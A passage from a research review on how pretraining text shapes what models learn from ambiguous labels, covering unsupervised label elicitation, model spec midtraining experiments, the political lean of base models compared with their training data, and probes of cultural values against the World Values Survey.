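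The sum is mutual predictability. *I*(*D*) counts pairs of labels that contradict each other under a simple rule, such as that two different answers to the same problem cannot both be correct. This penalty stops the algorithm from giving every example the same label, which would make each label trivial to predict. The weight α starts at 50, and the researchers sometimes lower it to speed up the search.

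Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm builds one up gradually.

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. It draws another example, which may already have a label, and assigns the label that the model considers most probable given the rest of the set.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, it tries the consistent combinations for that pair and keeps the best-scoring one.
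4. It keeps the change if the total score has risen. If the score has fallen by Δ, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the "temperature" *T* starts at 10 and declines.

With their settings, the algorithm accepts a change that lowers the score by 2 about 80% of the time at the first step and about a third of the time by the hundredth. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor set of labels. The algorithm visits each example between two and four times on average.

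Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. The consistency rule leaves four ways to label them. Two of these mix principles, for example by approving of both honesty and cheating, so the model would have trouble predicting the labels for one pair of claims from the labels for the other. The other two each follow a single principle, with one approving of honesty and correct code and the other approving of lying and cheating. The first of these scores higher because it fits what the model already understands by "harmless". Pretraining therefore determines both the concept the model uses to label the claims and which behaviors count as good under it.

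The same arithmetic applies to kind lies, where a strict set of labels and a lenient set could both be coherent. Suppose the model gives each label a typical probability of 0.9 under the lenient set and 0.8 under the strict one (both figures invented). Over 100 stories, the lenient set is ahead by 100 × ln(0.9/0.8), or about 11.8, before multiplying by α. That is equivalent to odds of roughly 130,000 to 1. Because a small difference on each story adds up to a near-certain choice for the whole dataset, a method of this kind would probably return the more salient moral code everywhere, not a mixture of the two.

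On ordinary benchmarks, Llama 3 models trained on their own ICM labels scored about a point lower than models trained on correct labels, with 77.0% against 78.1% in mathematics and 90.9% against 92.0% on TruthfulQA. The task closest to a moral one was Alpaca, where the model decides which of two replies is more helpful and harmless. Models trained on ICM labels scored 68.0% on it, and models trained on human annotators' labels scored 65.5%.

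In the Alpaca comparison, each human training label came from one annotator, while the test labels were majority votes of four. A model that already had a good sense of the typical opinion would have an advantage on that test, even if it were no better at judging individual pairs. That explanation fits the hypothesis, but a better grasp of helpfulness would produce the same result. A later section covers ICM on moral benchmarks proper.

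Two of the checks are more directly relevant to weak labels. In one, Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted correct labels until they were only as accurate as the ICM labels, then used each set as examples in a prompt. The ICM labels always did substantially better. They suspect this is because the ICM labels fit the model's own understanding of the task, presumably including where that understanding is mistaken. In the other check, on TruthfulQA with the 8-billion-parameter model, they made all the starting labels wrong. Accuracy dropped only moderately, because the search could correct those labels later. A salient concept did override a handful of bad labels here, but ordinary fine-tuning has no step that lets a model rewrite its supervisor's labels.

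### A private taste in poems

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM should fail, based on a personal preference for poems about the sun. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the word "sun", and labelled that one as better. They told the 70-billion-parameter Llama model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing.

The word "sun" is common and appears in many poems, and a model could surely tell which of two poems contains it. But the model had no reason to connect the word with "better". Salience therefore depends on the question, and a model may not use a concept to answer even when that concept is familiar and easy to detect.

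The supervisor who objects to kind lies has a similar problem to the person who loves the sun, and possibly a worse one. Whether a poem mentions the sun probably has little to do with its quality, so the model's usual standard agreed with that person's preference about half the time. But a model that applied the lenient rule to kind lies would disagree with the supervisor on nearly every story that contains one, and without labels nothing would correct it.

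### Politics ahead of facts

In the benchmarks on which ICM did well, correctness is probably the most prominent difference between examples. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets where it is not. They compared several ways of getting answers from base models without labels for the task itself. Some used prompts, including a method similar to ICM that needs less compute and repeatedly feeds the model's own answers back to it as examples. Others used probes, trained either without labels or on a much easier labelled task, such as saying which of two numbers is larger.

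In the first experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had to pick the correct one of two solutions to mathematics problems with added distractions. When the prompt mentioned that a professor favoured one solution, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. This suggests that an authority's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

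The result closest to the hypothesis comes from LIAR, a dataset of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement has one label for factual correctness and another for political stance, and the two are uncorrelated. Every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones when the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, and most methods' answers still did when the prompt asked whether it was factually correct. The exceptions were ensembles of many probes, each built from a different direction of variation in the activations.

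A similar thing happened with comments from news sites. When the task was to identify sexually explicit comments, every method except the repeated prompting produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better.

Canavan and colleagues conclude that political leaning is more salient to the model than factual correctness. Part of the result may instead arise because an 8-billion-parameter model lacks the knowledge to check many PolitiFact statements, while their wording often reveals the speaker's politics. The finding would still be relevant to morals, because a student model that can't infer the intended concept from its supervisor's labels may well use a related concept that is easier to detect.

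Their other relevant experiment mixed mathematics with politics. Llama 3.1 70B had to score solutions to mathematics problems together with normative claims, such as the claim that the right to bear arms is fundamental to personal liberty. The researchers wanted extreme scores for the mathematics, which has right answers, and middling scores for the politics. They measured this by the share of the total variance that came from the mathematics scores:

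$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}$$

*G* stands for the mathematics scores, *P* for the political scores and μ for their averages. The measure approaches 1 if the political scores all fall in the middle of the mathematics scores, and equals 0.5 if the two sets look the same. Every method without labels for the task scored below 0.6, including some that ranked the mathematics solutions well. So the methods were generally about as confident about the politics as about the mathematics.

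Relative confidence can also be low without overconfidence, if the average scores for mathematics and politics differ. Suppose the mathematics scores have a variance of 1 and the political scores only 0.05, so that the method barely distinguishes one political claim from another. Relative confidence is 0.95 if the averages are equal, but falls to 0.33 if they are 2 apart. CCS had this problem, since it partly sorted the examples by the dataset they came from. The repeated prompting, however, was good at the mathematics and really was overconfident about politics. That is more worrying for moral labels, because a method that relies on a model's confidence, such as the confidence loss in the previous section, would treat the model's political opinions much like its arithmetic.

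Known remedies did not help much. *Cluster-norm* removes distracting features before a probe is trained. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) found that it significantly raised accuracy on prompts with random words added, but Canavan and colleagues found no appreciable gain when the distraction was a professor's opinion.

All of this concerns what a model does with no labels for the task. Canavan and colleagues tested neither supervised fine-tuning on the target task nor any weak-to-strong method. Their results support part of the hypothesis's second claim, that a model's default on a contested question can be political, but they don't show whether a few thousand flawed labels would change that default.

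### Common in text, or easy to apply?

The hypothesis assumes that a model falls back on the concepts most common in its pretraining text. Frequency and salience are surely related, since a model can't apply a concept it has never encountered. Burns and colleagues also found that training on more text can make a task easier to elicit. Before giving their student models any labels from ChatGPT's preference data, they trained them to predict the text of the conversations. This text included every reply, even those that raters had ranked last, but not the rankings. The extra training raised performance gap recovered (PGR) by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, measured against a ceiling model that had received the same training. Some replies may have come from people or stronger models, which could also have helped the students.

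But frequency can mean how often a subject comes up, how often people take one side of it, or how often knowing someone's side helps predict what they will write next. Pretraining rewards the last of these most directly. Suppose nine out of ten posts about kind lies excuse them. A model predicts these posts better if it defaults to the majority's leniency but detects when an author is one of the strict tenth, because the rest of that post will be different. Pretraining therefore favors representing both views.

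Some values are so widely shared that people seldom argue for them. Few posts explain why one should not push strangers down the stairs, for example, but a model could hardly predict stories and news reports without this value. Counting explicit moral opinions would therefore understate its importance. Salience also depends on which examples a researcher happens to put together. "Banana" and "Shed" can't have had any special importance in Chinchilla's pretraining text, but they became prominent because they divided the prompts in half.

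Recent work suggests that people's descriptions of values are a poor guide to how a model organises them. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four base models on one value at a time and measured how far each model shifted on other values. They took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its models, and had enough data to train on 49. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted the shifts (rank correlation 0.05). Similarity between the model's activations when it applied the values predicted them better (0.45).

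This evidence is indirect because Liu and colleagues measured similarity, not how often each value appears in text. Still, it is a reason not to infer what a model will do with a value directly from what people write about it. They also found that the pattern of similarities was much the same across models from two developers, with an average correlation of 0.84, so students from different families might fall back on fairly similar concepts. A direct test would count how often pretraining text takes each side of a moral question and compare the counts with the model's defaults. Such a test could start with the political make-up of training text, which the next section covers.

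### Changing what the model reads first

A stronger test would be to change the text a model was trained on before it saw the labels, keep the labels the same, and check whether it learns something different from them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Model Spec Midtraining*, using cheese as the subject. A model spec is a developer's description of how a model should behave, and midtraining is extra training on documents between pretraining and fine-tuning.

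The researchers wanted ambiguous labels, so they wrote chats in which the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Someone might have those preferences because they like affordable things, because they like American things, or simply because of taste. The researchers then wrote two specs, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by attachment to America, and generated a varied set of documents discussing each. They trained one copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on each set. They then gave both copies general training in following instructions and trained them on the same cheese chats.

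The two models learned different values. The one trained on documents about affordability favored cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, none of which appeared in the chats. The other gave more pro-American answers to economic and cultural questions. Li and colleagues repeated the training with four random seeds. They also tested models trained on the documents but not the cheese chats and found a weaker effect, which suggests that the chats activated a value the documents had supplied.

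This is the closest thing to a causal test of the idea that earlier text decides how a model interprets ambiguous labels. However, unlike ordinary web text, the documents were synthetic, and the researchers designed them around the preferences that the labels would later express. One of the released *Model Spec Midtraining* documents is a mock survey of the food preferences of Llama, Meta's assistant, and another is a review of Monterey Jack with Llama as the reviewer. So the model was trained on text saying that it liked certain cheeses and why. Web text about kind lies contains many people's opinions and seldom identifies any of them as the model's own.

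The timing was also favourable. In the online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers explained that the base model was trained on the documents before it learned, in instruction training, that it was Llama. In ordinary pretraining, the relevant text is scattered among all the other text.

The effect was also less dependable than the original experiment suggested. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) repeated the cheese experiment as closely as they could on six models, though some of the original data and scoring code was unavailable. They separated two possible effects of the documents. Reading about America could make a model more pro-American regardless of what training came next, or it could change what the model learned from the cheese chats. To isolate the second effect, they measured how much the chats changed a value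 in a model that had read the documents, then subtracted the change in a model that had not.

| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | **+0.160** |
| Gemma | **+0.115** | +0.043 |
| OLMo | −0.008 | **+0.092** |
| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | **+0.199** | +0.010 |
| Granite | **+0.084** | **+0.062** |

Bold marks the six results that clearly differ from zero, and Gemma's result for America is marginal. Llama, the family that Li and colleagues used, showed the largest effect for America and none for affordability. Each cell comes from a single training run, so the differences between models may be partly luck. The OLMo, Qwen and Mistral Nemo models that had read about America were more pro-American without the cheese chats than with them. Baines and colleagues call the effects at this scale small and inconsistent. They found stronger evidence that the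 documents changed the models' values directly. That would be enough for the hypothesis, since a model can only fall back on a value it already has.

The researchers got a much larger effect in a setting they designed themselves. A model acts as a dispatcher for trading ships and can choose crews either by the lowest price or by the rules of an invented charter. The researchers trained two copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) of documents about one kind of dispatcher or the other. They then gave both copies the same 8,192 examples, in which the cheapest crew was always the one to choose under the charter. In tests where price and charter conflicted, the charter-trained copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the price-trained copy chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

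The world, rules and terminology were mostly fictional, so the models had few relevant associations from pretraining. This makes the comparison clean, but it also removes the competition between values that exists on real moral questions.

The kind of text mattered as well as the amount. In a related experiment, the fine-tuning examples covered only five of the charter's seven clauses. The documents covered all seven, and they raised GLM-4.5-Air's adherence to the two clauses missing from the examples from 19% to 53%. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced worked cases involving those two clauses with the same amount of general description. If the same holds for moral text, stories in which people face consequences for lying might affect a model more than an equal amount of text stating that lying is wrong.

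The main result depended on the examples being ambiguous. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with cases that favoured price over the charter cut the charter-trained copy's rate of following the charter from 90% to 13%. The reverse change cut the price-trained copy's rate of choosing the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%. This agrees with the calculation in the previous section, in which only labels on disputed cases could shift the odds between two rules. However, the contrary examples were free of noise, and a weak supervisor's labels would not be. The charter-trained copy still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so a questionnaire about its values would not have detected the change.

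## Which way do base models lean politically, and does their training text explain it?

Canavan and colleagues found that a model can be very sensitive to political leaning, but such a model need not favour either side. The hypothesis also claims that a student's prior favours the positions most common on the web. Politics is convenient for testing this claim because researchers can count how often each side appears in a sample of training text, then ask the model about the same issues.

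Most published measurements of political lean are of little use here because they come from chat models. The student in these experiments is usually a base model. A chat model has already been trained on demonstrations and human preferences, which can have a political lean themselves.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) showed the difference in models that are now obsolete. It compared nine models' answers to 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. A model scores 1 if its probabilities for the answers match the group's distribution, and the score falls the more probability would have to move, and the further along the answer scale, to make them match. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.774 with liberals and 0.773 with conservatives. A later OpenAI model tuned on human feedback,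 text-davinci-003, scored 0.721 with liberals and 0.683 with conservatives.

This work is weak evidence that base models lean right, although other papers sometimes cite it for that claim. Three of the four base models were closer to conservatives than to liberals, but by 0.014 at most. All four were closest to moderates, which could be an effect of the scoring. On a yes-or-no question, a model that gives each answer a probability of one half scores 1, the maximum, with a group that is evenly split, and 0.6 with a group that is split 90 to 10. A model that answers at random would therefore score closest to whichever group is most evenly split.

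### Asking a base model for its opinion

A base model may continue a survey question with an answer, another question or an advertisement. Researchers usually read off the probability of each permitted answer ("A", "B" and so on) and ignore everything else the model might have written. This method always produces an opinion, even when the model gives the permitted answers almost no probability. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) checked how much probability their models put on the two permitted answers. It was at least 99% for six of seven base models but 0.04% for Mistral 7B, so any preference computed for Mistral 7B reflects a tiny fraction of what it would have written.

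In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) instead let the base version of Llama 3.1 8B write freely from the openings of 84 sentences. It continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", and "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people". The model seems to have adopted whichever partisan voice the opening suggested. The chat version gave balanced summaries of both topics. Tam argues that the left lean reported for chat models may partly come from tests that don't allow balanced answers.

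These examples aren't a systematic count, but they suggest that a base model's political default depends on both the model and the prompt. A student fine-tuned on moral labels is trained on one fixed prompt format thousands of times, so its default under that format is the relevant one. Nobody seems to have measured political lean under the format used for fine-tuning.

### Counting the sides in training text

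Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) made the most direct comparison so far between training text and base models' positions in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They studied OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, three open model families whose pretraining datasets do not overlap. They excluded the code and mathematics portions of each dataset and drew a uniform random sample from the rest, about 500,000 documents from Dolma3 and 200,000 from most of the others. They then dropped documents not in English.

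Two language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with "neutral" also covering non-political documents. If only one model labelled a document as left- or right-leaning, the document received that label. If the models gave opposite leans, it received the stronger classifier's label.

| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma3 | Pretraining, OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
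| Dolmino3 | Late pretraining, OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Demonstrations | Supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference pairs | Later fine-tuning, OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

On average, only about 5.4% of the pretraining documents took a political side. The fine-tuning sets contained less political material, but it was far more one-sided, which is another reason to exclude chat models here.

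Dolma3 has 1.77 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. More than a third of its partisan documents therefore lean right, so the model's training data includes a great deal of text from both sides.

The classifier's errors probably affect the exact figures. On news articles with human labels, it correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true left-to-right ratios may be higher. It also labeled 14% of the neutral articles as partisan. Recipes and product pages must be easier to classify than news, but Ceron and colleagues do not report an error rate for ordinary web pages. That rate matters because about 95% of the documents are neutral. If the classifier wrongly flagged just 1% of them, those errors would be more than a sixth of all the documents it labeled partisan.

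A rougher check points the same way. In the three datasets that record web addresses, between 80% and 86% of the documents that came from a list of popular American news outlets came from left-leaning ones. (The list itself contains 74 left-leaning outlets and 20 right-leaning ones, so a high share was to be expected.)

### Do the models take the same positions as the text?

Ceron and colleagues compared text with models on eight policy issues. A second classifier labeled each partisan document as supporting or opposing a policy. The dataset's score was the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by their sum, so it runs from −1 (all opposing) to 1 (all supporting).

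For the models, they took 239 statements from European voting advice websites, which match voters with parties. One statement proposes free childcare for all parents on at least three days a week, and agreeing with it counts as support for an expanded welfare state. They wrote each statement in six ways, including a negated and a reversed version, which helps to expose a model that agrees with anything. They combined these with 12 different instructions and sampled 30 answers to each combination, for 2,160 answers per statement. The model's stance on a policy *p* is

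$$\text{stance}(p) = \frac{1}{|J_p|}\sum_{j \in J_p} a_{p,j}\, r_j$$

where *J*<sub>p</sub> is the set of statements that bear on the policy, *a*<sub>p,j</sub> records whether agreeing with statement *j* supports or opposes it, and *r*<sub>j</sub> is the model's response between −1 and 1. A model that agreed with the childcare statement in 60% of its answers and disagreed in the rest would have a response of 0.2.

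The base models' stances were weak but mostly leaned left. OLMo 3 and Falcon2 each had a statistically significant stance on six of the eight issues, and Pythia on four. Across the issues, OLMo 3's stances correlated with those of Dolma3 at 0.92 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.99), and Falcon2's with those of RefinedWeb at 0.88 (0.46 to 0.98). Pythia's correlation with The Pile was 0.66, which was not significant. Ceron and colleagues attribute this to the number of invalid answers Pythia gave.

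These correlations are weaker evidence than they look that the models took their positions from their training text. Each one rests on only eight points, and the way the issues are framed inflates it. The scores below, for two of the datasets, are calculated from the published document counts.

| Policy | Supporters are usually on the | The Pile | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | left | 0.54 | 0.59 |
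| Liberal society (minority rights, gender equality) | left | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Expanded welfare state | left | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Open foreign policy | left | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Liberal economic policy (free markets, deregulation) | right | −0.47 | −0.49 |
| Restrictive financial policy (spending cuts) | right | −0.47 | −0.41 |
| Law and order | right | −0.16 | −0.13 |
| Restrictive migration policy | right | −0.07 | −0.09 |

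The four left-wing policies all have positive scores and the four right-wing ones all have negative scores. A hypothetical model that leaned left by exactly the same amount on every issue would still have a correlation of 0.91 with RefinedWeb, slightly above Falcon2's 0.88, even though the text leans strongly on the environment and barely on migration. A correlation of this size therefore shows that the text and the model both lean left, but it gives almost no evidence that the model follows its text issue by issue.

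The datasets also resemble one another closely, with an average correlation of 0.96 between pairs. Dolma3 and The Pile correlate at 0.95, and it follows mathematically that OLMo 3's stances must correlate with The Pile at 0.75 or more, although The Pile is not in its training data. A common cause, such as the general lean of opinion in English-language text, would fit these results, and the hypothesis proposes roughly that. But the similarity between datasets makes it hard to tie a particular model's lean to a particular body of text. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations do not show that changing the data would change the model.

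Another mismatch is that the statements come from European politics, while the instructions to the document classifier described left and right in terms of American parties and slogans.

### The base models that seemed neutral

An earlier result appears to contradict all this. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. The models scored very close to the political centre, and most of their results were hard to tell from random answers.

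The base models' random-looking scores could simply reflect incoherent answers. On average, 42% of their responses were invalid, and the software retried each failed question up to ten times. When Rozado checked a sample of base-model responses by hand, his reading matched the software's only 56% of the time, compared with 93% for chat models. He called the base-model result inconclusive.

This kind of noise can hide a lean without reversing it. If a model gives a real answer half the time and a random one otherwise, its average score moves halfway to the centre. With enough answers, even a small lean should be detectable, and Ceron and colleagues collected about half a million per model. This could explain the difference between the two studies, but they also used different models and questions.

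In a follow-up study, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) gave six base models a long prompt of neutral questions and answers, to show them that their task was to answer, and then gave them three political orientation tests. The models still scored near the centre, but they leaned mildly left on three measures that let them write freely.

- They used more of the two-word phrases typical of Democrats in Congress, such as "gun violence", than of those typical of Republicans, such as "tax increases".
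- Another language model judged most of their policy recommendations to be left-leaning.
- They wrote somewhat more warmly about left-of-centre public figures.

The comparison suggests that the test format hid a small lean. Rozado also considers incoherent answers a likely cause of the discrepancy. Rozado points out that a weakness of the phrase count is that "gun violence" and "health insurance" may simply be more common in everyday English than the Republican phrases.

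Newer base models follow the format better but still don't always show a lean. Bladon and Bent described conflicts between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked models which country had acted more justifiably. They averaged the results over both orders of the countries. Five base models put nearly all their probability on the permitted answers but were close to neutral. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 base model showed no significant preference for or against China, whereas its chat version favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1.

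Failure to answer can't explain the neutrality of those five models, but a habit of choosing the first option might. Averaging over both orders would cancel that habit out, and a model can name a letter without weighing the story. Bladon and Bent say they cannot rule out a bias that their questions fail to bring out. Their study also concerns sympathy for a country rather than positions on welfare or the environment, and pretraining text could be lopsided about one and balanced about the other.

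Recent base models aren't always much less consistent than chat models, either. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether they supported posts by real politicians, using five wordings of the question. The figures below show the agreement between wordings.

| Model | Base | Tuned | Base, clear answers only | Tuned, clear answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
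| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9% | 61.7% | 70.1% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.8% | 49.5% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 56.5% | 54.2% | 63.0% | 70.3% |

The last two columns leave out "neutral" and "not sure", which the tuned models chose more often. On that comparison, tuning helps by only 0.4 to 7.3 points. So the incoherence that spoiled the tests on GPT-3 and Llama 2 is a poor reason to dismiss every newer measurement. Some stable preferences seem to date from pretraining, at least on trivial matters. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked a tuned OLMo 3 model for arbitrary choices, such as a popular butterfly. The answers that were most stable under rewording matched the base model's favourite 62% of the time, compared with 21% for the least stable.

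Overall, the evidence suggests that base models lean mildly left on domestic policy, but forced-choice tests on older models were too noisy to detect this.

### Changing the text

An experiment can show whether training text causes a political lean, which correlations alone can't. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of RoBERTa and GPT-2, two small and now very old models, on left-wing, centrist or right-wing text from either news sites or Reddit. Before and after, they tested each model with the Political Compass, which uses 62 statements to give a social score and an economic score, each between −10 and 10. RoBERTa fills in missing words rather than writing text, so they had it complete the sentence "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "disagree".

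The models generally moved toward the political lean of the text. After training on left-wing Reddit text, RoBERTa's social score went from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller. Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 on average and news text by 0.64, and training on more text or for more passes did not push the model to the extremes. Political text can therefore cause a political lean, but a modest amount of new text did not easily undo the original pretraining.

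Another part of the experiment is closer to a student model's situation. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the partisan versions of RoBERTa on identical labels to detect hate speech. The version trained on left-wing Reddit text was right about hate speech aimed at Black people 89.8% of the time, compared with 88.0% for the right-wing Reddit version. On hate speech aimed at white people, the right-wing version did better, with 86.9% to the left-wing version's 85.1%. The earlier text still affected the models' mistakes after they had learned from the same tens of thousands of labels. The effect was small, 1.8 points in each case, and the labels were ordinary human annotations with no deliberate noise.

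### Labels about facts, answers about politics

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) studied a different problem, but their experiment is a clear case of labels that leave a question open. They trained Pythia base models of three sizes as reward models to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets that covered science questions, encyclopaedia facts, common misconceptions and simple everyday facts. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each pairing a left-leaning statement with a right-leaning one on the same topic.

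The left-leaning statements received higher average scores in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the gap usually grew with model size. Fulay and colleagues examined two possible explanations other than political bias.

A keyword search and a check by another language model found political content in about 2% of the examples in the misconceptions dataset and under 1% in the other factual datasets. The researchers removed those examples before training, and the lean still appeared.

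Or the models might have picked up on style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more negations, for example, a model could learn to give lower scores to statements containing "not" and so appear left-leaning. To test this, the researchers trained a very simple model that sees only sequences of up to three words. On the everyday facts, which a language model had written, it showed the same lean, so style may well explain that result. On the other three datasets, its scores had no clear relation to those of the Pythia models.

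The cause is therefore uncertain. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned in pretraining how politicised some subjects are. Perhaps pretraining text links factual accuracy with the left on certain topics, so that a model trained to reward truth also rewards left-leaning statements. The statement pairs are another possible source, because GPT-3.5 wrote them and may have written one side's statements better.

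The lean also varied by topic. The truth-trained models favoured left-leaning statements on labour unions and LGBTQ+ rights, but right-leaning ones on taxation and the death penalty. Neither a uniform preference for the left nor a simple count of partisan documents would explain that pattern.

### Where a model has something to fall back on

The clearest defaults are on environmental protection, the welfare state and minority rights. The training text favours the left-wing position on all three by a wide margin, and the base models generally lean the same way. The finding is most reliable for environmental protection, because the human annotators who checked the document labels also agreed most on that topic (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement).

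The evidence conflicts on economic questions. The documents oppose free-market policies and spending cuts about as firmly as they support minority rights. But annotators agreed least about spending cuts (kappa 0.48), Pythia showed no clear stance on them, and the truth-trained Pythia models favored the right-wing side on tax. A student model's default might therefore depend on whether a question mentions corporations or tax bills.

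On foreign policy, the training text has a mild lean and Pythia has no notable one. The text is more evenly split on migration, where about 46% of the documents in The Pile and RefinedWeb that took a side supported more restriction. Pythia leaned slightly toward restriction, unlike the other models.

Base models have no dependable default on law and order. Of the documents that took a side, about 42% to 43% supported tougher policies. The document classifier was least precise on this issue, and every model except Pythia had only a very weak stance. A stance near zero may also hide strong, opposing stances that cancel out. The category covers policing, surveillance and criminal justice, and a model could be lenient on one and strict on another. The preference for right-leaning statements on the death penalty hints at this.

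The hypothesis therefore predicts different results for different issues. If a supervisor opposes stricter environmental rules and labels carelessly, a student that reverts should drift towards supporting those rules. If the same supervisor labels stories about prison sentences, the student has no strong majority view to revert to, so its errors should be closer to chance or to the supervisor's own. An experiment that included both issues could distinguish reversion from the general damage that noisy labels do.

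## Whose culture do base models reflect?

Many moral disagreements don't follow the division between left and right. People who agree about taxes may disagree about what adults owe their parents or whether religion should guide public life, and views on these questions often differ between countries. A student model that falls back on values common on the web could answer such questions quite differently depending on whose writing the prompt leads it to draw on.

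### Turning a survey into sentences with a gap

Most of this research compares models with the World Values Survey (WVS), which has collected views on religion, family, politics and ethics from people around the world since 1981. Its latest wave ran from 2017 to 2022. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) explains that the survey samples the general population and is conducted in each region's main languages.

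One survey question is whether army rule is a good or bad way to govern a country. A base model may not answer a question like this at all, so *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein, 2022) turned the survey's questions into sentences for a model to complete.

1. They rewrote the item as "Having the army rule is very ___" and chose "good" and "bad" as the two possible answers.
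2. They translated the sentence into each language with an answer already in place, to keep the grammar right, and then removed the answer.
3. They read off the probability the model gave to each answer and took the difference of the logarithms, log *P*(good) − log *P*(bad).
4. They ranked countries by these scores and compared the ranking with the survey's.

Suppose a model gives "good" a probability of 0.02 and "bad" 0.08 in one language, for a score of −1.4. In another language, the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.05, for a score of −0.5 (all figures are invented). The method treats the second language as more favourable to army rule. But the score may be higher because the word for "good" is more common in that language, and the method does not correct for this.

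### Models with pretraining only

Arora and colleagues tested three models that fill in missing words, mBERT, XLM and XLM-R, in 13 languages that each belong mainly to one country. These pretrained models have no assistant training, though they are tiny by today's standards. The language affected the answers, which differed significantly for 42% to 51% of country pairs, depending on the model. But these differences did not match those in the survey. None of the 33 correlations (one for each of 11 question categories in each of the three models) was significant.

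With 13 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate match. The small sample is a weaker explanation for the results on ethical values, where the three models' scores correlated with one another at 0.47 to 0.79 but with the survey at almost exactly zero. The models had evidently picked up something in common other than national opinion, perhaps the values of people who write online or just the frequencies of the answer words.

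In *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3 less formally. They asked it to summarise texts with clear values, such as an Australian firearms law and a speech by Angela Merkel about refugees, and checked whether the summaries changed those values. The summary of the firearms law warned about lost liberties, and the summary of the Merkel speech called for limits on immigration. The researchers concluded that the altered values often matched majority opinion in the United States.

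Their study is better as a source of examples than as a measurement. They ran each text three to five times and judged the results themselves, and some of the summaries may simply have been wrong. The survey figures don't always support the American reading. A majority of Americans (69.5%) chose freedom over security, but so did a majority of Australians (51.2%).

*The Echoes of Multilinguality* (Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova, 2024) later tested three sizes of mT5, a multilingual model with up to 1.2 billion parameters, on the same kind of sentences. Before fine-tuning, the models' answers again correlated poorly with the survey. The three sizes agreed on about 80% of the questions, so the answers were not purely random.

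### What the chat models add

Most newer studies test chat models, often by naming a country in the prompt. For example, *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) asks four recent chat models 101 survey questions in seven languages and examines whether naming the country brings their answers closer to those of its people. This tests how well a model can imitate a country on request, but provides little evidence about what a base model does by default.

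Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, came closer to measuring a default by using the prompt's language as a proxy for the country. They asked six chat models from Google and OpenAI to imagine surveying ten random people about a topic, then compared the share in favour in these imagined surveys with real survey results. When prompted in English, all six models gave answers closer to American values than to those of the language's home countries. The same was true of five models in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese.

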